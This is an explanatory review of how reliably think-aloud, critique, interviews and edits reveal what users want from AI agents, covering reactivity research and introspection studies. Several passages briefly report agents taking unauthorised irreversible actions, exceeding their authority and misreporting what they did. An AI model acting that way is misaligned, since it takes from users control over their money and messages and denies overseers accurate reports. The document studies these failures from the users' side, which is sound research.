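# How reliable are think-aloud and critique methods for learning what users want from AI agents?

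## How people are asked what they want from an agent, and how the answers are tested

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person rather than only answering questions, as a chatbot does. It can search websites, fill in forms and spend money. A traveller might tell an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket at the lowest fare, and the traveller then discovers that the itinerary includes an extremely long layover. They would happily have paid more to avoid it, but never said so. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this case in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce a new version of an old problem in economics. Economists usually worry that someone hired to act for another person has interests of their own. Here the purchase went wrong because the traveller's instruction left out part of what they wanted.

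The program in this story is a *delegated agent*, an AI system that carries out a task for a person and makes choices without the person approving each one. The traveller approved a purchase, and the agent chose the airline, the route and the layover. The *specification* is the information the agent has about what the person wants. Here it was a single sentence, but a list of requirements, a personal profile or a record of past bookings would also count. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a specification from a person, and typing one sentence into a box is about the easiest.

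Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that leaving some discretion to the agent is unavoidable, because people delegate in short phrases such as "fix a piece of code" and leave the agent to plan the work, choose the actions and decide what to report back. Designers therefore look for methods that draw out more of what a person cares about. Most of these methods, and most of the evidence about them, come from usability testing and psychology. Few studies have tested them directly with delegated agents, and most of those date from 2025 and 2026.

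### What the participant does

In a *concurrent think-aloud*, people say their thoughts while they do the task. The traveller would talk about fares, airports and arrival times while searching for flights. *Task-Centered User Interface Design* (Lewis and Rieman, 1993), a textbook that adapts Lewis's 1982 report for IBM, gives the whole instruction as "Tell me what you are thinking about as you work." The observer may add "keep talking" but should not ask "Why did you do that?", because people will make up an answer to almost any question.

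Thinking aloud changes when an agent does much of the task. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people think aloud in 20-minute tasks with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants spent much of that time watching the agent work, and the interviewer periodically asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next. Their answers were closer to commentary on the agent's work than to a record of their own thinking. In *Talking Out Loud Is Not the Same as Thinking Aloud*, Hughes (2012) makes a related distinction. He finds it very valuable when people think aloud about a task, but rates their opinions about a design as "so-so at best". The two are hard to separate in practice. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, notes that participants drift into explanations and redesign proposals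 even when the instructions aim to prevent it. Psychologists sort such remarks into levels according to the extra thinking they require.

In a *retrospective think-aloud*, people work in silence and report their thoughts afterwards, often while they watch a recording. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) describes a typical session in which participants used an AI search tool and took notes in silence for 25 minutes, then commented on the screen recording for 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers chose this order to spare participants the effort of talking while they worked. Versions of the method differ in what people are shown as they comment (nothing, a video, or a video overlaid with their own eye movements) and in whether they comment right after the task or after a delay.

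In *critique*, a person says what is right or wrong with a proposal, a finished result or the record of an agent's actions. An itinerary takes a minute to judge, but an action record can take much longer. In the user study in *Atlas* (2026), 14 participants reviewed runs in which an agent had researched questions they had submitted. The average run lasted 84 minutes and left behind 170 documents and other artifacts, along with 22 options that the agent had put off and six that it had ruled out. Nobody reads all of that closely, so people who critique a long run are in effect judging only a sample of it.

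An *interview* asks about the person and can happen before there is any work to look at. Some interviews are narrow. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for the company's San Francisco employees, AI agents bought and sold on people's behalf. Anthropic's model Claude first asked the 69 participants what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). Others are very broad. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on topics from their childhood to their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The researchers then had a language model use the transcripts to answer other questions as each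 person would.

People can say what they want in their own words, in a *written instruction*, or show it through *choices between options*. Ellis and Huang collected both from the same people. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a free-form instruction for an agent that would choose for them later. They had at least a minute to write and could still see their earlier choices. The traveller might similarly choose between a $900 fare with a 20-hour layover and a $1,100 fare with a three-hour one. A handful of such choices would show that layovers matter, and roughly how much, even if the traveller never mentioned them.

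Finally, people *edit* an agent's work, and software uses the changes to infer what they want. *DoubleAgents* (2025) drafts plans and emails for its user. A language model compares each draft with the user's version and writes a short summary of the difference, for instance that the user struck two names from an outreach plan and kept others who were faculty members, or replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) calls edits a natural form of feedback. They take little extra effort, since people would make most of them anyway. But they require a draft, so this method can't be used on actions the agent has already taken, such as buying a ticket.

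### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling one of these methods reliable may mean that the same person gives the same answer twice, that the report matches what the person thought, or that the answer predicts what the person will later choose and be satisfied with. Researchers test each of these claims differently.

Consistency is the easiest quality to test, because researchers only have to ask the same questions again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses and said which they would prefer to receive. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, against the 50% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the result led the researchers to drop all the "slightly better" judgements from their later tests as too unstable. Park and colleagues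 found more consistency with survey questions. After two weeks, people repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. Many of those questions concern religion, politics or family, on which people probably have more settled views than on two drafts of a chatbot's reply.

A report's *veridicality*, or whether it matches the thought, is harder to establish because thoughts leave no independent record. Usability researchers use eye movements as a stand-in. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues that Hertzum reviews, 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned in retrospective reports matched what they had looked at. Another 9% were misstatements, and 3% were fabrications, meaning elements the person had never looked at. This is reassuring about what people attended to, but eye movements don't reveal people's reasons, such as whether the layover or the fare decided the matter for the traveller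 who looked at both.

Tests of *predictive validity* check predictions against evidence that was held back. Ellis and Huang's participants made 13 new lottery choices after writing their instructions. The researchers gave one agent a person's written instruction and another agent the same person's earlier choices, then measured each agent's *match rate*, the share of new choices it predicted correctly. They did not tell participants that the new choices would be used to judge the predictions, so nobody had a reason to choose in line with their own instruction. How satisfied people are after the agent acts is also worth predicting, but satisfaction ratings have their own distortions.

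An answer can have some of these properties without the others, as the flight example shows. The traveller would probably request the cheapest flight whether asked on Monday or on Friday. The request would also be a faithful report, because price was what the traveller had in mind. But it would not reliably predict which itinerary they would accept, because they would turn down the cheapest flight if it had a long layover.

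### How inconsistency limits prediction

Consistency does not guarantee good prediction, but a lack of it puts a limit on how good prediction can look. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the relation, which Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, states as the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

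X and Y are two measures taken from the same people. In this formula, "reliability" means only statistical consistency. It runs from 0, where a score is all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. The true correlation is the one that error-free measures would show. It cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Suppose a study interviews travellers to score how much each one minds layovers, then correlates those scores with their satisfaction with the trips an agent booked. If the interview scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the satisfaction scores 0.7, the highest correlation the study could expect to find is the square root of 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.65, even if a dislike of layovers determined satisfaction completely. If the study finds a correlation of 0.5, dividing it by 0.65 gives an estimated true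 correlation of 0.77. The interview has therefore done rather well, although 0.5 looks mediocre when compared with a perfect score of 1.

Doubling the number of comparable interview questions would raise the reliability of the score from 0.6 to 0.75, and the ceiling from 0.65 to 0.72, according to a related formula that Ellis also gives.

The correction also matters in real data. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and actual answers to survey questions with ordered options, which rises to 0.74 after correcting for inconsistency in both the people's and the model's answers. People's own answers, given two weeks apart, correlated at 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by the square root of 0.76 corrects for the people's inconsistency alone and gives 0.73. Nearly all of the correction therefore comes from the people's inconsistency.

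The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which isn't true if a person's bad mood affects their answers to both. It also describes what to expect on average, and an estimate from a single sample can be far from the true value. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, where the true correlation was 0.80, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

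Match rates are percentages and need different arithmetic. If each judgement is a choice between two responses, the 68% agreement after three days could arise in at least two ways. People may have a real favourite in every pair but name the wrong one a fifth of the time. Two answers would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and an agent that always picked the favourite would match 80% of the answers. Or people may have firm favourites in 36% of the pairs and pick at random in the rest, in which case no agent could match more than 68% on average. An agent with a match rate of 70% might be well below the maximum or already close to it, and the retest figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

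### Why finding faults is easier than writing a specification

Designers first used think-aloud to find faults in interfaces. After a session, Lewis and Rieman list every difficulty users had and, where the data allow, guess at the cause. In one of their examples, the messages and documentation of a menu-driven system for law offices used the word "parameter" throughout, and test users read it as "perimeter". The designers could learn that they had picked the wrong word without asking anyone to explain a preference or predict a future choice.

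Think-aloud finds usability faults that have already happened in front of an observer, but a specification has to settle what an agent should do in situations nobody has met yet, including how much of one good thing to give up for another. Many of Shome and colleagues' participants wanted to pick flights themselves because their criteria (frequent flyer miles, number of stops, time of day) depended on one another and were hard for them to turn into instructions. One participant said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". The study identified five usability barriers, including agents that presume trust and agents that bury people in progress messages. Think-aloud worked well for finding these problems, but a designer could act on all five and still not know which flight any of the 31 participants would have wanted.

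Mistakes in users' reports also do less damage when the reports are used to find faults in a design than when they are used to specify what an agent should do. Lewis and Rieman warn that some of what test users say will be wrong, and advise designers to treat comments as input to their own judgement. A designer can discard a bad comment, or wait to see whether the next participant has the same trouble. An agent acts directly on the specification, so the user may not discover an omission until the agent has spent the money. Lewis and Rieman see a similar asymmetry in ratings. Low ratings from many test users mean the designer has a problem, but many high ratings are no reason to stop worrying.

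The specification must cover the agent's conduct as well as its results. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send emails and change files. They often tolerated imperfect output, but not unauthorised actions that were irreversible or visible to others. A specification that described the desired email perfectly but left out whether the agent was allowed to send it would have missed what these students minded most. The sample was small and the students were new to delegation, so the finding may not hold for people who have used agents for years.

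People find it harder to spot an agent's faults when they aren't watching it work. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents go wrong, from exceeding their authority to misreporting what they did. Without prompting, participants failed to mention many kinds of failure, and concrete scenarios helped them remember. They considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice as well, but Mittal and colleagues did not measure whether people would have caught them. Shome and colleagues did see people miss failures, and under much easier conditions. Operator often froze without an error message, and some participants did not realise that it had failed, even though they were looking at the screen and an interviewer was asking them what was going on.

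## Whether thinking aloud changes what people do and choose

Shome and colleagues' interviewer asked participants what they expected the agent to do next, and the question may have changed the session. Someone who has to state an expectation must first form one, and may then watch the agent more closely than they would at home. Psychologists call it *reactivity* when reporting itself changes a person's thoughts, behaviour or preferences. If people want different things when they talk to a researcher, a specification based on these sessions will be slightly wrong, because the agent will later act for people who aren't talking to a researcher.

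### Three levels of verbalisation

Ericsson and Simon set out the standard theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which they later expanded into a book. It starts from short-term memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Talking should not change people's thinking if they say only what is already in short-term memory, but it should if the instruction makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon use this idea to sort remarks into three levels, which are easiest to see in the example of a traveller watching an agent book a flight.

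At Level 1, the thought is already in words, as when the traveller adds a bag fee to the fare in their head and says "eleven hundred plus sixty, eleven sixty". Ericsson and Simon predict that saying this aloud changes nothing about their thinking, including its speed.

At Level 2, the traveller has to put a non-verbal thought into words. For example, they picture the route on a map and say "that goes the long way round". Finding the words may slow them down, but they should still have the same thoughts in the same order.

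Level 3 requires additional thinking. If the interviewer asks why the traveller dislikes that route, a traveller who felt only slight reluctance has to search their memory for a reason or work one out, and the reason is still on their mind when the next itinerary appears. Ericsson and Simon also count as Level 3 any instruction to report only one kind of thing. Their example is drivers who must call out every traffic hazard, and so have to keep checking whether what they see qualifies. Telling the traveller to "speak up whenever the agent does something you don't like" would require the same constant checking.

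Several early experiments that Ericsson and Simon review fit these predictions. Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud while they worked out which feature distinguished the letters in a pair. On average, they solved as many problems as 20 participants who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) instead asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions and then did much better on a harder version. In a follow-up, Wilder and Harvey (1971) found that people who stated their reasons silently to themselves saved as many moves as people who spoke. The improvement therefore seems to have come from looking for reasons, not from speaking.

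### The average effect, and some exceptions

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies that compared people's performance while verbalising with performance in silence. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) gives the main results. In 47 studies with 1,995 participants, people who did plain think-aloud (Levels 1 and 2 only) performed as well as silent participants but took longer. In 27 studies with 875 participants, researchers also asked for explanations, and whether people verbalised accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance (a correlation of about 0.5).

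Double and Birney (2019) report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that explaining usually helped. But it can hurt when time is short. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a simulated forest fire in which people who had to give reasons for their actions did worse than people who stayed silent.

Plain think-aloud can also change performance. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that asks people to complete visual patterns. Younger adults showed no such gain, and the researchers could not explain the difference. In an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues, people who thought aloud solved fewer spatial puzzles than silent participants but just as many verbal ones.

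Hertzum and Holmegaard found another exception, which is relevant to supervising agents. They had 32 people break four-digit codes, and in three quarters of the tasks a notification interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. Thinking aloud had no overall effect on how many codes people broke. But people who thought aloud took 3.71 seconds to respond to an interruption, compared with 3.38 for those who worked silently. When the notifications were purely visual, they also broke more of the codes, 63% compared with 39%. Hertzum and Holmegaard consider several explanations and find that none fits all of their data, and with only 16 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, agents also interrupt people with progress messages and requests for approval, so results from people who worked on one puzzle without interruptions may not apply to someone handling those messages.

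### When talking changed choices between gambles

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, doubted that anyone could tell from theory alone which tasks thinking aloud would not affect. They gave 24 students four tasks: unscrambling five-letter anagrams, choosing between two gambles, completing Raven's matrices, and adding three three-digit numbers in their heads. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report afterwards. Every task had 45 scored trials, and students earned five cents for each correct answer.

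The results didn't follow the pattern that Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts. Under the theory, thinking aloud shouldn't affect performance on anagrams and gambles, since people handle them as words and numbers. It could affect addition, because the partial sums already fill short-term memory, and Raven's matrices, because people must translate pictures into words.

| Task | Expected from the theory | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time on correct trials, silent and aloud |
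|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Safe | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | Safe | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | At risk | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |
| Addition | At risk | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |

Each comparison is between six students who talked and six who didn't, so the sizes of the differences are rough estimates. The gambles result still matters most here, because the gambles task is the only one of the four that resembles choosing what to buy.

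The resemblance is weaker than it looks, though. Russo and colleagues told the students to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which is the probability of winning multiplied by the prize. For example, a 32% chance of $6.90 has an expected payoff of $2.21, and a 54% chance of $4.30 has one of $2.32, so the second gamble was correct. "Accuracy" therefore meant doing the multiplication well, and a student who picked the first gamble because they preferred a chance at $6.90 would have been marked wrong. Ellis and Huang's participants also chose between lotteries, but they were free to choose whichever they liked.

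So the experiment suggests that talking changed how carefully the students compared two options. It does not show that talking changes how much risk people want to take. Russo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the students expected others to see their mistakes and gave up effort-saving shortcuts. Consistent with this, accuracy mostly moved in the same direction when students worked in silence but knew they would have to report their thoughts afterwards.

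When thinking aloud makes people more careful with a puzzle, they get closer to the correct answer, and a researcher can measure the improvement. Preferences have no correct answer, so a researcher would have no score to show that thinking aloud had changed how someone chooses. For example, a traveller who normally books the first tolerable flight might, with a researcher listening, work out how many dollars each hour saved would cost. In the record they would seem to trade money for time quite precisely, and an agent would then book flights on that basis.

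The silent choice isn't necessarily the truer one, either. Russo and colleagues point out that people may be as motivated in some real situations as they are when someone is listening. With no one listening, the traveller might well do the arithmetic for a $1,100 ticket but not for a $60 one.

### A larger test with a number puzzle

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. Participants played the Game of 24, in which they add, subtract, multiply and divide four numbers to make 24. The researchers asked 640 people to think aloud and gave 60 others no such instruction. Everyone had ten problems and up to three minutes for each.

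People who thought aloud solved 49% of their problems, and a control group solved 53% of the same problems (p = 0.067). Talkers also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7 (p = 0.008). Wurgaft and colleagues then checked whether talking made particular problems harder, which would suggest that people were solving them differently. The same problems tended to be easy or hard for both groups. The share of correct answers per problem correlated at 0.79 between talkers and controls, which was not significantly different from the 0.83 correlation between two random groups of talkers.

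This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. A rough calculation from the p-value puts the plausible loss between zero and eight percentage points. In *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think‐Alouds and Eye Tracking*, Godfroid and Spino (2015) argue that a non-significant difference cannot establish that a method is harmless, and that researchers should instead run equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. When Godfroid and Spino did this with advanced learners of English, thinking aloud left reading comprehension unchanged but slightly improved recognition of new words.

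The Game of 24 experiment also showed how often people fail to think aloud when no researcher is in the room. Software checked the microphone every 20 seconds and told quiet participants to speak up, but 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings still contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. After this and other exclusions, Wurgaft and colleagues kept 4,947 recordings from 541 people. Researchers can't apply the same filter to a silent control group, so the remaining think-aloud participants may be more cooperative or more verbal than the control group.

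The researchers used a language model to turn each of those transcripts into a diagram of the steps the person had tried, rather than reading them all themselves. To check the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand. All seven models they tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best models came fairly close. The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which coded everything in under two hours for $74. They estimate that the same work would have taken people 816 hours. They used the diagrams to analyze how people search for a solution, but not to compare solution rates and times.

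### Classic and relaxed thinking aloud

Usability testers distinguish *classic* thinking aloud, in which the researcher says little more than "keep talking", from *relaxed* thinking aloud, in which the researcher also invites opinions, feelings, expectations and reasons. Relaxed sessions include Level 3 remarks by design.

*Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared classic and relaxed thinking aloud with silent work on websites. Classic thinking aloud had little effect except to prolong the tasks. In the relaxed sessions, people took longer, looked around the pages more, navigated more within and between pages, and reported a higher mental workload. The usability consultancy MeasuringU notes that the silent tasks in the relaxed sessions also took longer, so talking may not explain all of the extra time. People reached correct solutions about equally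 often in every condition. A researcher who looked only at the answers would therefore have missed the change in how people explored the sites. That change is a problem if the aim is to learn which options someone would have considered on their own.

Questions from a moderator can also change how satisfied people are. *Think aloud protocol can influence results of usability testing* (Murphy and Olmsted-Hawala, 2013) describes an experiment at the US Census Bureau that compared three styles of thinking aloud with working in silence. In the most active style, coaching, the test administrator asked things like "Did you notice that link up here?", told people they were doing great and asked them to explain their clicks. Coached participants completed tasks more accurately and were more satisfied with the website than the other three groups. In the two quieter styles, the administrator either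 said only "keep talking" or added an occasional "mm-hmm", and the results were similar to the silent group's.

Coaching mixes hints, praise and requests for reasons, so the experiment can't show which of them raised satisfaction. But coached participants don't seem to have complained less. *Think-aloud protocols* (Olmsted-Hawala, Murphy and colleagues, 2010), which reports a study with the same four conditions and 80 participants, found no significant difference between the three talking groups in the number of signs of frustration or positive comments. A friendly interviewer sitting beside someone using an agent could plausibly raise their rating of the agent without making it less frustrating to use.

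Thinking aloud appears to lower ratings slightly when no moderator is present. Sauro and Lewis, in *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?*, combined ten remote studies in which 423 participants did tasks on travel, restaurant and property websites. On seven-point scales, participants who thought aloud rated the tasks as less easy (5.2 against 5.5 for silent participants) and were less confident that they had succeeded (5.9 against 6.1). They also completed fewer tasks (78% against 82%), but this difference was too small for the sample to confirm.

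The results varied from one study to the next. Three of the ten studies used essentially the same task, booking seats for two from Denver to Los Angeles on United's website. Participants who thought aloud found the task easier than silent participants did in the first study, but harder in both repeats. Sauro and Lewis suspect that changing fares and seat availability contributed. Anyone who tests an agent on live websites will face the same problem.

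Thinking aloud may also affect results by changing who stays in the study. Sauro and Lewis report in *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* that 50% of people dropped out when asked to think aloud, compared with 19% of those asked only to share their screen. People who mind being recorded are probably underrepresented among those who stayed, and they may well want different things from an agent that reads their email.

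### From puzzles to preferences

To conclude from the puzzle experiments that thinking aloud leaves preferences unchanged, we have to assume that talking leaves puzzle performance unchanged, that people who perform the same are thinking the same way, that choosing what one wants involves the same kind of thinking as solving puzzles, and that people in real sessions do only plain think-aloud.

The claim about performance holds up well on average. Besides the meta-analysis, *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports two studies with 201 people who answered verbal trick questions, and those who thought aloud did as well as a control group. But a specification is usually for one person, and averages can hide opposite effects on different people. Double and Birney found such effects with a different kind of report, in which people rated their confidence after each item of Raven's matrices.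 Giving these ratings improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of people who weren't. Whether thinking aloud does the same is an open question that comparing group averages can't answer.

Thinking aloud may change how people reach a choice even when they choose the same thing. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti (1989) on choosing products, a task closer to the traveller's than any puzzle. People who thought aloud chose the same products as people who stayed silent, but organised the choice more around product attributes and less around brands. Someone choosing a flight while thinking aloud might compare all the fares and then all the layovers, while a silent person might assess one airline's offer as a whole. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* reports a conflicting result, based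 on a computer record of what people looked up. Talking changed how long people took, but not the amount or pattern of information they gathered or the accuracy of their judgements.

If Biehal and Chakravarti are right, thinking aloud could leave the traveller's choice unchanged and still mislead a designer who uses the transcript to specify the agent. The transcript would contain plenty about fares and layovers but little about the airline. The resulting agent might do well on routes like the one in the session, but on other routes book an airline the traveller would never have considered.

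The argument is weakest where it compares solving puzzles to having preferences. Ericsson and Simon's theory covers the thoughts that guide people through a task, and in the 1993 edition of their book they "exclude feelings from the thoughts we will consider", as Hertzum and Holmegaard note. A preference can consist largely of a feeling, such as unease about a tight connection, and the theory gives no reason to expect that putting such a feeling into words leaves it unchanged.

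Asking people for reasons can change even a choice with no correct answer. *Motivating Risky Choices Increases Risk Taking* reports an experiment using the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, in which opening more boxes earns more money but also makes it more likely that one of them contains a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Participants who first had to write a justification for their choice took more risk than those who simply chose. This fits the theory, since a written justification is a Level 3 report. The result counts against asking "why", but it doesn't show how plain think-aloud affects the same choice.

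Plain think-aloud is also hard to obtain. Sauro and Lewis coded 27 recordings of unmoderated sessions and found that 27% of the remarks explained a decision. Interviewers in studies of agents may also ask directly for reasons. For many such sessions, the 27 studies with explanations are therefore a better guide than the 47 without.

Researchers could test the effect on preferences directly by randomly assigning people to think aloud or stay silent and comparing what they choose. Sauro and Lewis came close in two studies that asked participants to find Denver hotels meeting several criteria and then decide which one best suited their preferences. The published results cover completion, ease and confidence, but not whether the two groups picked different hotels. With about 20 people in each group, the studies could have reliably detected only a very large difference. If talking raised the share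 of travellers choosing a nonstop flight from 50% to 55%, for example, an experiment with one choice per person would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

Reporting can also affect people's later choices. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues pooled 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intend or expect to do something makes them somewhat more likely to do it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for socially desirable behaviour. A traveller who tells an interviewer that they mean to choose lower-emission flights may then choose more of them for a while. If a researcher tests the specification against those choices, it will look more accurate than it is, because the interview helped produce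 the behaviour that the specification predicted. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing the later choices of people who were interviewed with those of people who weren't.

### Thinking aloud to an AI system

People can also think aloud to an AI system itself. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) looks at people who wrote to an AI assistant while working on a task and later worked without it. Those whose messages contained more thinking aloud did better on their own. Wordiness didn't explain the link, since the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.35 after the researchers controlled for the number of turns, the total words or the words per turn. In a second study, which used the game Connect Four, the correlation was weaker, at 0.18.

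These are correlations, and nobody told the participants how much to think aloud. People who reason well may be more inclined to write their reasoning down. The measure was also task skill, which is weak evidence of how people instruct an agent, how far they trust it or whether they accept its work.

Experiments on those questions will have to account for the fact that an agent, unlike a puzzle, can respond to what the person says. Ericsson and Simon's theory doesn't cover this. If the traveller mutters "not another night in an airport" and the agent drops the long layovers, the traveller may end up more satisfied because the agent had more information, because talking changed what the traveller wanted, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that works in silence, one that talks to a recorder the agent can't access, and one that talks to the agent. Comparing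 the first two groups would show how talking affects the person, and comparing the last two would show how much it helps to give the agent access to what the person says.

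## Whether people can say why they prefer something

A user who rejects an itinerary by saying "not another night in an airport" might object to all overnight layovers, long layovers at any hour, or only that airport. The agent needs this information to book the next trip. Designers therefore like to ask "Why did you reject that option?", because a reason also applies to options the user hasn't seen yet. This only works if the stated reason is what led the person to reject the option, and if giving it doesn't change what they want.

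### The case against asking why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They accepted that people know a great deal about their own minds, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. But on their account, people can't observe how one thing led to another, so they infer it from general theories. Someone explaining why they enjoyed a party thinks about why people generally enjoy parties, settles on the company, and perhaps checks that the guests weren't people they dislike. This feels like introspection, and the answer is correct whenever the general theory happens to fit.

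In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. When students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

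These explanations may be less wrong than they look. If 10% of students would have given the expected word without the cue, then the cue probably made no difference to about half of the cued students who gave it. For them, "My mother uses Tide" could have been true. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the factor they manipulated was often only one of several causes, and that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

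An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson also report, tested the theory more directly. Women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. A separate group of "observers", who never saw the application, guessed how facts like these would affect someone's ratings.

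For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects of the five facts, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for the other ratings, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. On all four ratings, readers and observers gave similar answers, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same general theories about what influences people. They proposed that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the situation.

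### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application experiment and concluded that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. They thought researchers should study when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

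The statistics in that experiment are fragile because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. A rough calculation that treats the five facts as a random sample gives a plausible range of −0.94 to 0.79 for the correlation of −0.31. The readers could therefore have been badly wrong or quite accurate about what made them like the applicant. Averages also can't show whether individual readers knew what had influenced them.

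Ericsson and Simon took a much more favourable view of verbal reports. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats the two positions as the poles of a debate about introspection and quotes their 1984 description of such reports as "a rich source of data". But the two sides were partly talking about different kinds of report. Ericsson and Simon mainly defended reports of thoughts people had while doing a task, and their own theory holds that answering a request for reasons requires extra thinking. A shopper who said "this pair feels softer" while handling the stockings might have reported a real thought, even if the pair's position made it seem softer. A designer could trust that remark as a record of the shopper's impression and still be wrong to conclude that softness explained the choice.

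### When the attributes are listed in a table

Later researchers often asked people how much weight they gave each attribute of an option, then compared the answers with weights estimated in other ways, such as from the choices people made. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that the two sets of weights typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found closer agreement. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices.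 The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Among participants who had used more than one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

The researchers also ran a version of the outsider test. New participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations averaged 0.17 lower than the choosers' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Morris and colleagues think the choosers' advantage probably came from introspection, but it could also have come from memories of earlier choices or beliefs about themselves. The source hardly matters to a designer, because in each case people could report something about their preferences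 that an outsider could not work out from 100 of their choices.

The result surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

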